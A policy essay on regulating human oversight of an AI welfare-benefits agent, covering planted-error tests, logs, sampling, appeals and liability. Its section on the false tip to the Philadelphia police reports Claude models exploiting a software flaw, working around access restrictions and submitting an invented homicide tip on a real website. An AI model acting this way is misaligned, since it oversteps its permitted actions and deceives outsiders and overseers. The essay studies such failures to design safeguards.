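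Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many errors users catch.

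Supervising for a long time may even make people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails. They add that developers often train AI systems on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training could produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries.

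This feedback loop is still a hypothesis, but there is some direct evidence that people lose skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain part of the fall.

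### Where people do catch errors

Human checking has also worked. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine gives similar examples from UK child welfare and of people who took over a self-driving car in time.

People are most useful when they know something the system doesn't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of AI agents. The scientist caught only 12% to 26% of the errors that some of the agents introduced, but also checked whether the results made physical sense, while the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) likewise attributes good results with AI to asking questions, checking for errors and relying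 on the output only as much as it deserves.

An officer adds little by rereading the agent's summary. Phoning the claimant may reveal an error that the summary doesn't show, such as the employer having reported the same wages twice.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

An override rate is the share of a system's decisions that people change. It is easy to count, and Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But the rate does not show whether officers changed the right decisions. The table assumes 1,000 suspensions, of which 40 are wrong:

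| Officer | Overrides | Wrongful suspensions caught | Correct suspensions cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Catches 60% of errors | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Cancels one case in 25 at random | 40 | about 2 | about 38 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low override rate may mean only that the agent is usually right. A higher rate doesn't prove that officers catch errors, since the perfect officer and the random one both override 4% of suspensions, and an office could meet a legal minimum by cancelling suspensions at random. To interpret the rate, a regulator has to know how many suspensions were wrong, and the office's records won't contain that number if nobody noticed the errors.

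### Requirements a regulator can test

Competence is easiest to test on old cases whose right answers the city already knows. Officers could decide a set of these before they start supervising and once a year afterwards. They also need regular practice, and Gan and Gan describe two American rules that a legislature could adapt. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to fly. Each of the city's officers might have to decide 20 claims a month without the agent, which would take less than seven hours.

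**Time per case** determines how many officers the city needs. It is safer to allow 20 minutes than the 15 assumed so far, so that officers can open the original documents and record their reasons. If an eight-hour day includes six hours of casework, each officer can examine 18 cases. At €40 an hour for the full day, the city would need:

| What officers examine | Cases a day | Officers | Wages a year |
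|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1,000 | 56 | €4.3 million |
| Suspensions only | 50 | 3 | €230,000 |

Examining only suspensions would cost about €800 for each wrongful suspension prevented if officers caught 60% of the wrongful ones, and about €3,500 if they caught only 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers.

A minimum time for each file would be easy to fake, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it. A workload ceiling of 18 cases a day per officer is harder to avoid, if the law specifies what happens to the cases above it. Three officers can examine 54 cases a day. With ordinary variation around an average of 50, more than 54 arrive on about one day in four, and if one officer is ill, the other two can examine only 36. Payments in the remaining cases should continue until an officer has time to examine them.

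The city also cannot infer the workload from the agent's advertised accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other.

**Access to the evidence** means that officers can open every document in the file, including those the agent ignored, and contact the claimant. An auditor can test this by logging in as an officer and trying to find a particular letter. The order in which officers see things matters too. Green recommends asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the machine's, as do Mitchell and colleagues, so an officer might read the payslips before the agent's reasons.

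**Authority** to reject a decision is weakened if approving takes one click but rejecting takes a page of reasons, or if managers reward officers for closing cases quickly. A regulator can count the steps, read the bonus rules and check whether officers who frequently override the system get worse appraisals. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should oversee a system if they benefit when its output is approved, which would exclude a manager with a savings target.

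### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure how many errors officers catch is to add deliberately wrong suspensions to their ordinary work and count how many they reject. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such a test for companies where AI agents do much of the work, and notes that American regulators already require comparable tests in other high-risk sectors. It found no published test of the people who review agents' work at leading AI companies, although outside testers have tried to get harmful actions past those companies' automatic monitors.

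Spain's AI supervisor would keep deliberate errors out of live use because they could harm a real person. Planted cases can avoid that harm if they concern invented claimants or if approving them has no effect. In Anthropic's study, for example, the dangerous command never ran.

The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the officers' catch rate precisely. If officers catch 18 of 30, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. If they catch 180 of 300, the range narrows to between 54% and 65%. Planting 300 errors a year, or 25 a month, adds just over eight hours of work a month.

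A catch rate is also meaningless without the false-alarm rate, since an officer who rejects everything catches every error. In a numerical model by Gan and Gan, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increased the catch rate from 21.5% to 50.6% without any improvement in skill. In the benefits office, the same rise would increase the number of correct suspensions cancelled each month from 48 to 192.

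The planted errors must also resemble the agent's real ones. If testers plant absurd incomes because these are easy to invent, officers will learn to spot them but still miss omitted letters.

A legislature can base the pass mark on the harm it is willing to accept. If the agent makes 40 wrongful suspensions a month and the approved assessment allows 10, officers must catch 75% of them, so officers who catch 60% fail. If the company halves the agent's errors to 20, a catch rate of 50% is enough. This gives the company a reason to improve the agent instead of relying on the city's officers to correct it.

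Planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could use the results to punish staff. That would repeat the scapegoating Green describes. An officer who misses many errors may need a break, training or different work, but if most officers miss them, the problem is probably the workload or the software.

### Drop the requirement, strengthen it or demand proof

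The case for dropping the human requirement is strongest where AI already does better than people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that adding a person to such decisions has repeatedly worsened results unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. The city could replace its three officers with a second program that compares each suspension with the file. But if both programs misread the same employer's payslips, the second would approve the first one's mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

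A city without such officers might also have nobody able to take over when the software failed. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with a very good automatic checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. With a weaker checker, it catches 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures come from assumed inputs, but a city that bought its agent to save on wages could plausibly stop paying for practice too.

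Mitchell and colleagues would strengthen human oversight with enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while with an agent the person has to authorise actions in a long plan already under way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes adding people to monitor the system as a whole. This makes sense because an officer with 18 files cannot see that the agent asks people born abroad for more documents than other people.

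Some evidence suggests that supervisors can improve. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. Green doubts that training and better design can fully solve the problem, because organisations buy an algorithm that outperforms their staff at some task and then ask the same staff to check it.

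Green would therefore **shift the burden of proof**. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show by experiment that its form of oversight works. Without that evidence, everyone would assume that the oversight did not work. If the agency provided it, the public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. The article in The Parliament Magazine also calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

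This would be expensive for a small city, and laboratory results may not hold in an office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial tasks. Planting errors in officers' ordinary work reduces this problem, and cities that use the same agent could share the cost of designing the errors. Green's harder objection is that even perfect oversight would make an unjust system easier to defend. A high catch rate would not show whether software should decide who loses a subsistence income.

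Requiring proof that officers catch errors still seems the best of these options for suspensions. It lets a city keep any form of oversight it can show works, and it tests the officers in a particular office instead of relying on a general argument about human nature. But the law has to specify what happens after a failed test. If the city could respond by dismissing its officers and letting the agent act alone, it would save money by training them badly. The agent should instead lose its role in suspensions until the officers pass.

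A clause on these lines could read:

> Where this Act requires a person to examine an AI system's decisions, the deployer shall show before use, and every year afterwards, that those persons catch at least [percentage] of realistic planted errors and wrongly reject no more than [percentage] of correct decisions; until it has shown this, it shall not use the system for those decisions. The deployer shall give them the training, evidence and time they need, limit the number of cases each examines in a day, and not penalise them for overriding the system. [Alternative: The deployer shall assign oversight to persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority.]

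## Requiring review after the decision

Officers who pass their yearly test will still miss some wrongful suspensions, and the agent makes another 19,000 decisions a month that may take effect before anyone examines them. The law therefore also needs duties that apply after a decision. The claimant should have a right to a fresh decision by a person, and the city and the company should have to examine the agent's whole record even if no one complains. For simplicity, this section uses the agent's 40 wrongful suspensions a month without subtracting any that officers catch.

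### What a claimant can demand

A useful review gives the claimant notice of the decision, the reasons for it, a chance to answer, and a new decision by someone who can change the result. Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires part of this. When a solely automated decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

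A benefits office would rarely rely on either. It would instead need an authorising law, for which the GDPR requires only "suitable measures" to protect people. The preamble recommends the full set of rights "in any case", but is not binding by itself. A legislature that authorises the benefit agent should therefore write these rights into the statute.

Article 22(3) does not mention reasons. The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her unable to pay. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

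An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had to explain the score properly or at least say why it could not. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought that to check the result she needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

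The EU judges decided that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex the system is, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

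The benefit agent could meet this standard with a short letter: "We counted €1,800 in wages for March. If we had counted €900, your payment would have continued." A claimant whose employer had reported the same €900 twice would see the mistake. But the letter would not show that the agent had ignored the claimant's earlier explanation of the duplication. A drafter could require the city to list the documents the agent used and the ones it left out.

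The words "actually applied" matter especially for AI agents, because a language model can write a convincing explanation afterwards that doesn't match what led to the decision. The city can check that explanation only against a record made while the agent was working.

### The British safeguards and the EU's pending changes

The UK's rules leave fewer gaps. Article 22C of its version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as amended by the 2025 Act, covers every significant decision based on personal data and made solely by automated means. The organisation must inform people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A minister can add requirements by regulation but cannot use this power to amend Article 22C. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA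 world*, the rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the information must concern the person's own case, so a city could not just repeat its general privacy notice. When it announces a decision, the city would have to explain how to challenge it. It would then have to respond to a challenge within one month, or three if the case is complex. A household whose benefit was wrongly suspended would go without €700 over one month, or €2,100 over three.

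The EU may change its own rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of data law amendments proposed by the European Commission. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change.

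The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Parliament expects to have its own in February, and negotiations can't start until then, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Article 22(3) and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling therefore still apply unchanged. The ruling rests on Article 15, the right to see one's own data, so a drafter should also watch for changes to that article.

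### Harm during and after the wait

Neither Article 22(3) nor Article 22C keeps a decision from taking effect while the affected person waits for a review. In Michigan, Grant Bauserman protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund. The simplest remedy is to continue the payment until a human reviewer has decided the case again.

The city could object that everyone would then ask for a review. If all 960 correctly suspended households asked each month, continuing their payments would cost about €22,400 for each day the reviews took. Two weeks of reviews would cost more than €300,000, several times what the agent saves in a month. If only one household in ten asked, the cost would be about €2,240 a day. Even if the city recovered some of this money, it would have a good reason to finish reviews quickly. A legislature that found the cost too high could limit the rule to payments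 that are a household's main income.

Some harms, such as an eviction or a job lost because of a letter about suspected fraud, remain after a successful review. The law can require the city to send a correction to everyone who received the false statement, which may help if it arrives early enough. For harms this hard to reverse, a right to review is a poor substitute for having an officer examine the case before the decision.

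### The reviewer who repeats the machine

A review can also fail if the reviewer reads only the agent's summary, sees "undeclared income of €900" and confirms the suspension. The claimant then receives the agent's reasons again, signed by a human.

The ICO advises giving reviewers the original facts as well as the system's data, and requiring them to consider any new evidence from the person. A stricter law could also require that the reviewer did not approve the original suspension, reaches a provisional view before reading the agent's reasons, and answers the claimant's argument in writing. The reviewer should not ask the same agent to summarise the appeal, since it might leave out the same letter.

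A regulator can test for this problem with the city's own figures. Suppose 4% of suspensions are wrong, and people who appeal are at least as likely as others to have been wrongly suspended. The chance that 100 appeals include no wrongful suspension is then less than 2%. A city that rejects 100 appeals in a row is therefore probably not deciding them afresh.

The reviewer also needs the power to question the rules themselves. Otherwise, a bad rule like those in Michigan's logic trees will produce the same mistake again.

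### What an agent's log must hold

To examine the system as a whole, the city needs a log, a record that software makes automatically as the agent works. Storing the input, the output and the software version may be enough for a program that makes one decision, but an agent's final decision can depend on a small action it took weeks earlier.

Two logs of the earlier example, in which a typing error in an address led the agent to close a claim, could look like this:

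| Step | Log of results only | Log of linked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the address | No entry | Old and new address, and the document the agent relied on |
| Sends a question | "Letter sent" | Full text, the address used and a link to the address change |
| Waits for a reply | "No reply" | The deadline, the rule that set it and any returned post |
| Closes the claim | "Closed, no reply" | Links to all the earlier steps and the name of anyone who approved the closure |

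Someone who reads the middle column would conclude that the claimant ignored the city. The right-hand column leads back to the typing error.

The log should therefore record, for every step, what the agent read, what it did, how other systems responded and which earlier steps it relied on. It should also identify the software version, the agent's instructions and powers at that moment, and any person who approved or blocked the action. The ICO recommends an audit trail of the key decision points and wants organisations to understand why the system rejected any alternatives it considered. The agent's notes about its reasons are useful, but an investigator should compare them with its actions. Separate software should write the log so that the agent cannot edit it.

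The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for decisions about benefits. Bauserman's benefits ended in March 2014, and the agency withdrew its findings against him 18 months later. A safer rule would require deployers to keep the log for as long as the city can reclaim money or the claimant can challenge the decision. Keeping logs longer also increases the damage from a leak, so the law should limit who can open them.

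If the agent takes 15 steps per decision, it produces 300,000 log entries a month. Storing them is cheap, but an officer would need 5,000 hours to spend one minute on each, so the city has to choose which cases to read.

### Why complaints cannot replace sampling

Reviewing only the cases in which someone complains costs the least, but it can miss most of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent suspends 1,000 households a month and one in ten appeals, whether or not the suspension was right. The city receives 100 appeals, four of them from wrongly suspended households. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse only four suspensions. The city could then report an error rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 4%.

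People may not challenge a decision because they do not understand the letter or assume that the computer is right. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, adds that people often do not know that AI is being used in a way that affects them. The best evidence that an unchallenged decision can still be wrong comes from Michigan, where the agency later reversed about 44,000 of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

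A random sample of suspensions does not depend on who complains. If 4% of suspensions are wrong, the smallest sample with at least a 95% chance of including a wrongful one is 74, since the chance that it includes none is 0.96⁷⁴, or about 4.9%. Examining 74 suspensions at 20 minutes each takes about 25 hours and costs just under €1,000 a month.

Finding an error takes a smaller sample than measuring the error rate. A sample of 74 would contain about three errors on average, but finding three is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 11%. After a year, the city would have examined 888 suspensions. If 36 were wrong, the range would narrow to roughly 3% to 6%.

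Sampling also works well against slow faults, such as the misread payslips that led to eight extra wrongful suspensions a day without reaching the daily cap. After a month, that fault would have affected 160 households, and a sample of 74 would contain about 13 errors instead of three. The city could then stop the fault instead of letting it run all year.

A small sample is much less likely to find a rare fault than a common one. If a fault affects five of the month's 1,000 suspensions, a sample of 74 has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. The city should therefore add targeted checks, for example after a software update or when the agent has taken an unusual series of steps. It should also sample refusals, letters and approvals, which can have different faults from suspensions.

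Software has to search the whole log to find very rare events. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for tests in which Anthropic's models had mistakenly reached the open internet. The search found four incidents, including attacks on outside systems. If ten of the transcripts recorded these incidents, a random sample of one million would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts and knew what to look for.

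Complaints are still valuable because claimants know things that are not in the file. When a complaint is upheld, the city should search for similar cases. The ICO notes that an organisation's spot checks do not satisfy a person's right to human intervention, because the person must be able to start the review. A law needs to require both spot checks and reviews that the affected person can start.

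### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's experience shows that an agent's action can go unnoticed for a long time even at a company that specialises in AI. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that in some cases the company's Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others they had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency.

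Anthropic told a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved murder, the model sent the Philadelphia police a form saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

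The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though by these dates the delay was nearly twelve weeks.

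The delay includes both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to report it, and a law has to address the two separately. The AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it. A company that checks its logs once a year could meet this deadline and still report an incident eleven months after it happened. The law should also set a maximum time between checks, which could be very short for actions that reach outsiders. It should require the report to give the dates of the event, its discovery and the notification, so that a regulator can see how long discovery and reporting each took.

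If the payslip fault went unnoticed for as long as the false tip, it would run for about 58 working days and affect about 460 households. A weekly check that caught the fault would limit the number to 40.

The police also had the tip in their records all along and could not have known that an AI model had invented it. An employer who receives a mistaken letter from the benefit agent is in the same position. The city should therefore have to notify the regulator and everyone who may have relied on a false statement. The duty should apply even if no harm followed, because a spam filter might not catch the next false tip.

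Anthropic published the report itself, and it switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A legislature should avoid leaving companies worse off for disclosing an incident than for staying silent. It could treat an incident more leniently if the company reports it promptly than if the regulator discovers it.

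### Reopening past cases

Suppose one claimant appeals and the reviewer discovers that the agent misread the employer's payslips. If the city corrects only that case, the other 159 households affected that month still go without their money. They may not know about the fault, and their time to appeal may have run out.

The law should require the city to find every case that the same fault may have affected and decide it again without waiting for an appeal. With a good log, the city can find these cases by searching for the employer's name and the software version. Examining 160 cases at 20 minutes each would take about 53 hours and cost around €2,100, far less than the €112,000 the city would owe those households for a single month.

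Governments often set deadlines for appeals so that old decisions become final. This is reasonable when each case has its own facts, but less so when the government's own software made the same mistake in all of them. It is harder to decide what to do about people who received too much. Recovering the overpayments would protect public money, but a household that spent one in good faith could fall into debt if the city demanded it back years later. The duty to reopen decisions because of faults in the agent should probably apply only in the claimant's favour.

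A clause on these lines could read:

> A deployer shall give every person whom an AI system's decision significantly affects the reasons actually applied and the evidence used, and on request shall have a competent person who took no part in the decision decide the case afresh within [10] days; until then, it shall not reduce or stop the person's main income. The provider and deployer shall keep a record of the system's linked steps that the system cannot alter, and the deployer shall examine a random sample of each type of decision every month. Whoever discovers a fault that has caused or could have caused significant harm shall report it to the authority and the people affected within [72 hours], and the deployer shall reopen every case that the fault may have affected. [Alternative: A deployer shall review an AI system's decision if the person affected requests this within [30] days, and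 shall report to the authority each year how many decisions it has changed.]

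## Deciding who carries the duties and how they are enforced

Several parties shared responsibility for MiDAS, and most claimants waited years before anyone paid them. A statute can prevent some of this by stating who must perform each duty and what happens if they don't.

### Giving each duty to the party that can perform it

The city cannot add a stop function to software it isn't able to edit, and the software company cannot hire the city's benefits officers. The AI Act therefore divides the duties roughly into design and use. The provider must build a system that people can oversee. Under Article 26, as Bauer explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the deployer must assign that oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. A fuller division could look like this:

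| Party | What it is best placed to do | Duties that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Change the software | Build the stop function, limits and log, test the agent, correct faults for every customer |
| Deployer | Choose the agent's tasks and powers | Staff the supervision, decide appeals, sample decisions, report faults |
| Whoever modifies the system | Identify what has changed | Repeat the tests and take over the provider's duties for the changed system |
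| Whoever connects several agents | See how they work together | Test the combination and keep a log that covers all of them |

Organisations usually modify the software they acquire, and under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the city's own programmers retrained the benefit agent to look for fraud, the city might have to meet the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

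Connecting agents can create a fault that none of them has alone. Suppose the benefit agent asks a payroll company's agent for a claimant's wages. The payroll agent reports pay before tax, as its manual specifies, but the benefit agent treats the figure as pay after tax. Both companies can show that their products passed every test. Only the organisation that connected the two agents could have tested them together.

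An agent may also create other agents to do parts of its work. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can trace responsibility through a chain of agents unless every agent has a registered owner from the start. They propose a public registry as part of a scheme they designed and are still testing in simulations. A legislature could start by requiring only that deployers keep their own list of the agents their systems create or deal with.

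For cases that fit none of these roles, Blycha and colleagues cite a test from Kolt, who would allocate liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. Kolt also warns against basing liability on how much control someone exercised, because an operator could then avoid liability by not controlling its agent.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* relies on a similar idea from economics, the "cheapest cost avoider". It is cheaper for the company to correct its payslip reader once for €200,000 than for 50 cities to each spend €20,000 a year catching the same mistakes by hand. Htin would make the developer responsible for robust technology and the deployer responsible for workable human supervision. Both would have to monitor the system and report failures.

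### The UK committee's findings

A contract can undo a sensible division of duties. In its report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks.

Suppose the city's contract limits the company's liability to one year's fee of €200,000. The agent's wrongful suspensions withhold €336,000 a year. Even if all of them came from a fault in the code, the city would bear €136,000 of the loss.

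The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of the report, proposes instead that everyone in the supply chain have a duty of due diligence that depends on their role and the gravity of the risk. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need prior approval. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. It could also pull systems off the market, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026). The committee also says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement.

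The Joint Committee on Human Rights' February transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), records the government's position before the report. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that existing laws on privacy, equality and human rights apply to AI as they do to any other technology. In most areas, regulators check compliance after release. When a committee member asked which regulators could block a system before release, Narayan pointed to the conditions for automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He also mentioned the AI Security Institute, a government body that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test advanced models before release.

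The government had two months to respond to the report. The deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Four days later, a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published similar criticism in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a power to halt deployment and inadequate liability and redress.

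Computer Weekly reports that some regulators instead gave evidence that their main constraint is capacity and resources, although the communications, data protection and equality regulators also have no power to refuse new AI products. Both limits can matter, and a new regulator with strong powers but few inspectors would still be reacting to complaints.

### Expected to use AI and answerable for it

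Blycha and colleagues describe how professionals at the end of this chain face legal risk whether or not they use AI. Many legal duties depend on what is reasonably practicable or what a competent professional would do. Once an AI tool is cheap and outperforms people, a professional who declines to use it may fall below that standard. But if the tool is an agent that acts faster than anyone can follow, a professional who uses it remains liable for actions that nobody could have supervised.

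Doctors are already close to this position. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) describes scenarios in which a physician could be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate diagnostic tool. A benefits manager might likewise face complaints both about claims that took six weeks and about the agent meant to speed them up.

A doctor can meet both duties by using a tool that reads scans and still looking at the scan. The duties conflict when the speed that makes a tool worth using also prevents anyone from checking it. Htin calls the person expected to check it a "liability sponge". When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been watching a television show, but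 Htin argues that people predictably lose attention when they have to monitor a system that nearly always works.

One remedy is to place the duty on whoever decides how much supervision is possible. It is fair to hold an officer responsible for examining 18 cases a day carefully, but the city's managers should be responsible if they assign 200. The paper on clinical care similarly suggests that hospitals audit AI models before buying them and formally protect clinicians who override flawed recommendations.

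### Whether existing liability law can cope

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, is more optimistic about existing law. According to Freshfields, the group's final statement on AI liability, published on 7 July 2026, concluded that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a special regime. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

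The Taskforce reasons that an AI system has no legal personality, so a person or company must answer for it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects courts to look first at contracts, and the law of negligence will usually cover the rest. A company that builds a specific application may owe a duty to the people the application affects, especially if the company knew that users would find errors hard to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model probably won't owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. Application developers and deployers may end up in a "squeezed middle", where they owe the victim compensation but cannot recover it from the model's developer.

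The Taskforce treats contracts as the normal way to allocate risk, while the parliamentary committee objects that powerful companies use them to escape it. The Taskforce is describing current private law, so its statement doesn't settle whether that allocation is fair.

The Taskforce answers some problems of proof well. If a company failed to keep records, a court can draw conclusions against it. Courts may also ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage, even if it was not the sole cause, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. The same summary says developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues think this exception is now narrow, because published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions. But the Taskforce accepts that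 at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to impose liability on AI providers unless the law develops.

Negligence law also gives a deployer little certainty beforehand about which precautions it must take. Htin explains negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution it failed to take, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. If officers who examine the cases catch 60% of the errors, preventing one wrongful suspension costs about €800. If a court counts only the missing €700, the city was not negligent. If one suspension in 100 ends in an eviction and the court values that at €20,000, the average harm rises to €900, and the city was negligent. A statute that requires the examination avoids this dispute over which harms count.

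### What the Product Liability Directive adds

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the recast Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence and now clearly covers software and AI systems. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

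The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

Yet a household that wrongly lost €700 would probably get nothing under the Directive. *The Institutional Window* (2026) points out that the Directive does not compensate pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. The household would have a better case if the suspension caused a medically recognised psychological illness. The Directive also holds the manufacturer liable, not a city that used a sound product badly. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made other claims easier to prove, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

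A statute on benefit agents would therefore need to create its own right to compensation, including for lost income. It could borrow the Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions.

### Fines, suspension orders, inspections and lawsuits

Each means of enforcement works at a different point and leaves something out:

| Means | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Can exceed what the offender saved | Does not stop the harm or pay the victim |
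| Order to suspend use | Stops the harm quickly | Can interrupt a service people depend on |
| Inspection | Can find faults nobody has complained about | Needs skilled staff |
| Civil liability | Pays the victim | Comes late and reaches few people |

The fine needed to deter a violation depends on how likely inspectors are to discover it. Suppose the city saves €230,000 a year by not employing the three officers who should examine suspensions. If an inspector has a one in 20 chance of discovering this each year, obeying the law is cheaper only if the fine exceeds €4.6 million. With a one in two chance, the threshold falls to €460,000. The weak enforcement of New York City's hiring law shows how low the chance can be.

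For most breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined, so the city might not be fined. If it were, its residents, including the claimants, would pay.

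A **suspension order** avoids this problem. The city loses the agent's savings every month until it corrects the fault. The loss is largest where the agent saves the most, and the regulator does not have to calculate it. Suspension is safe only if the city has kept the fallback described earlier.

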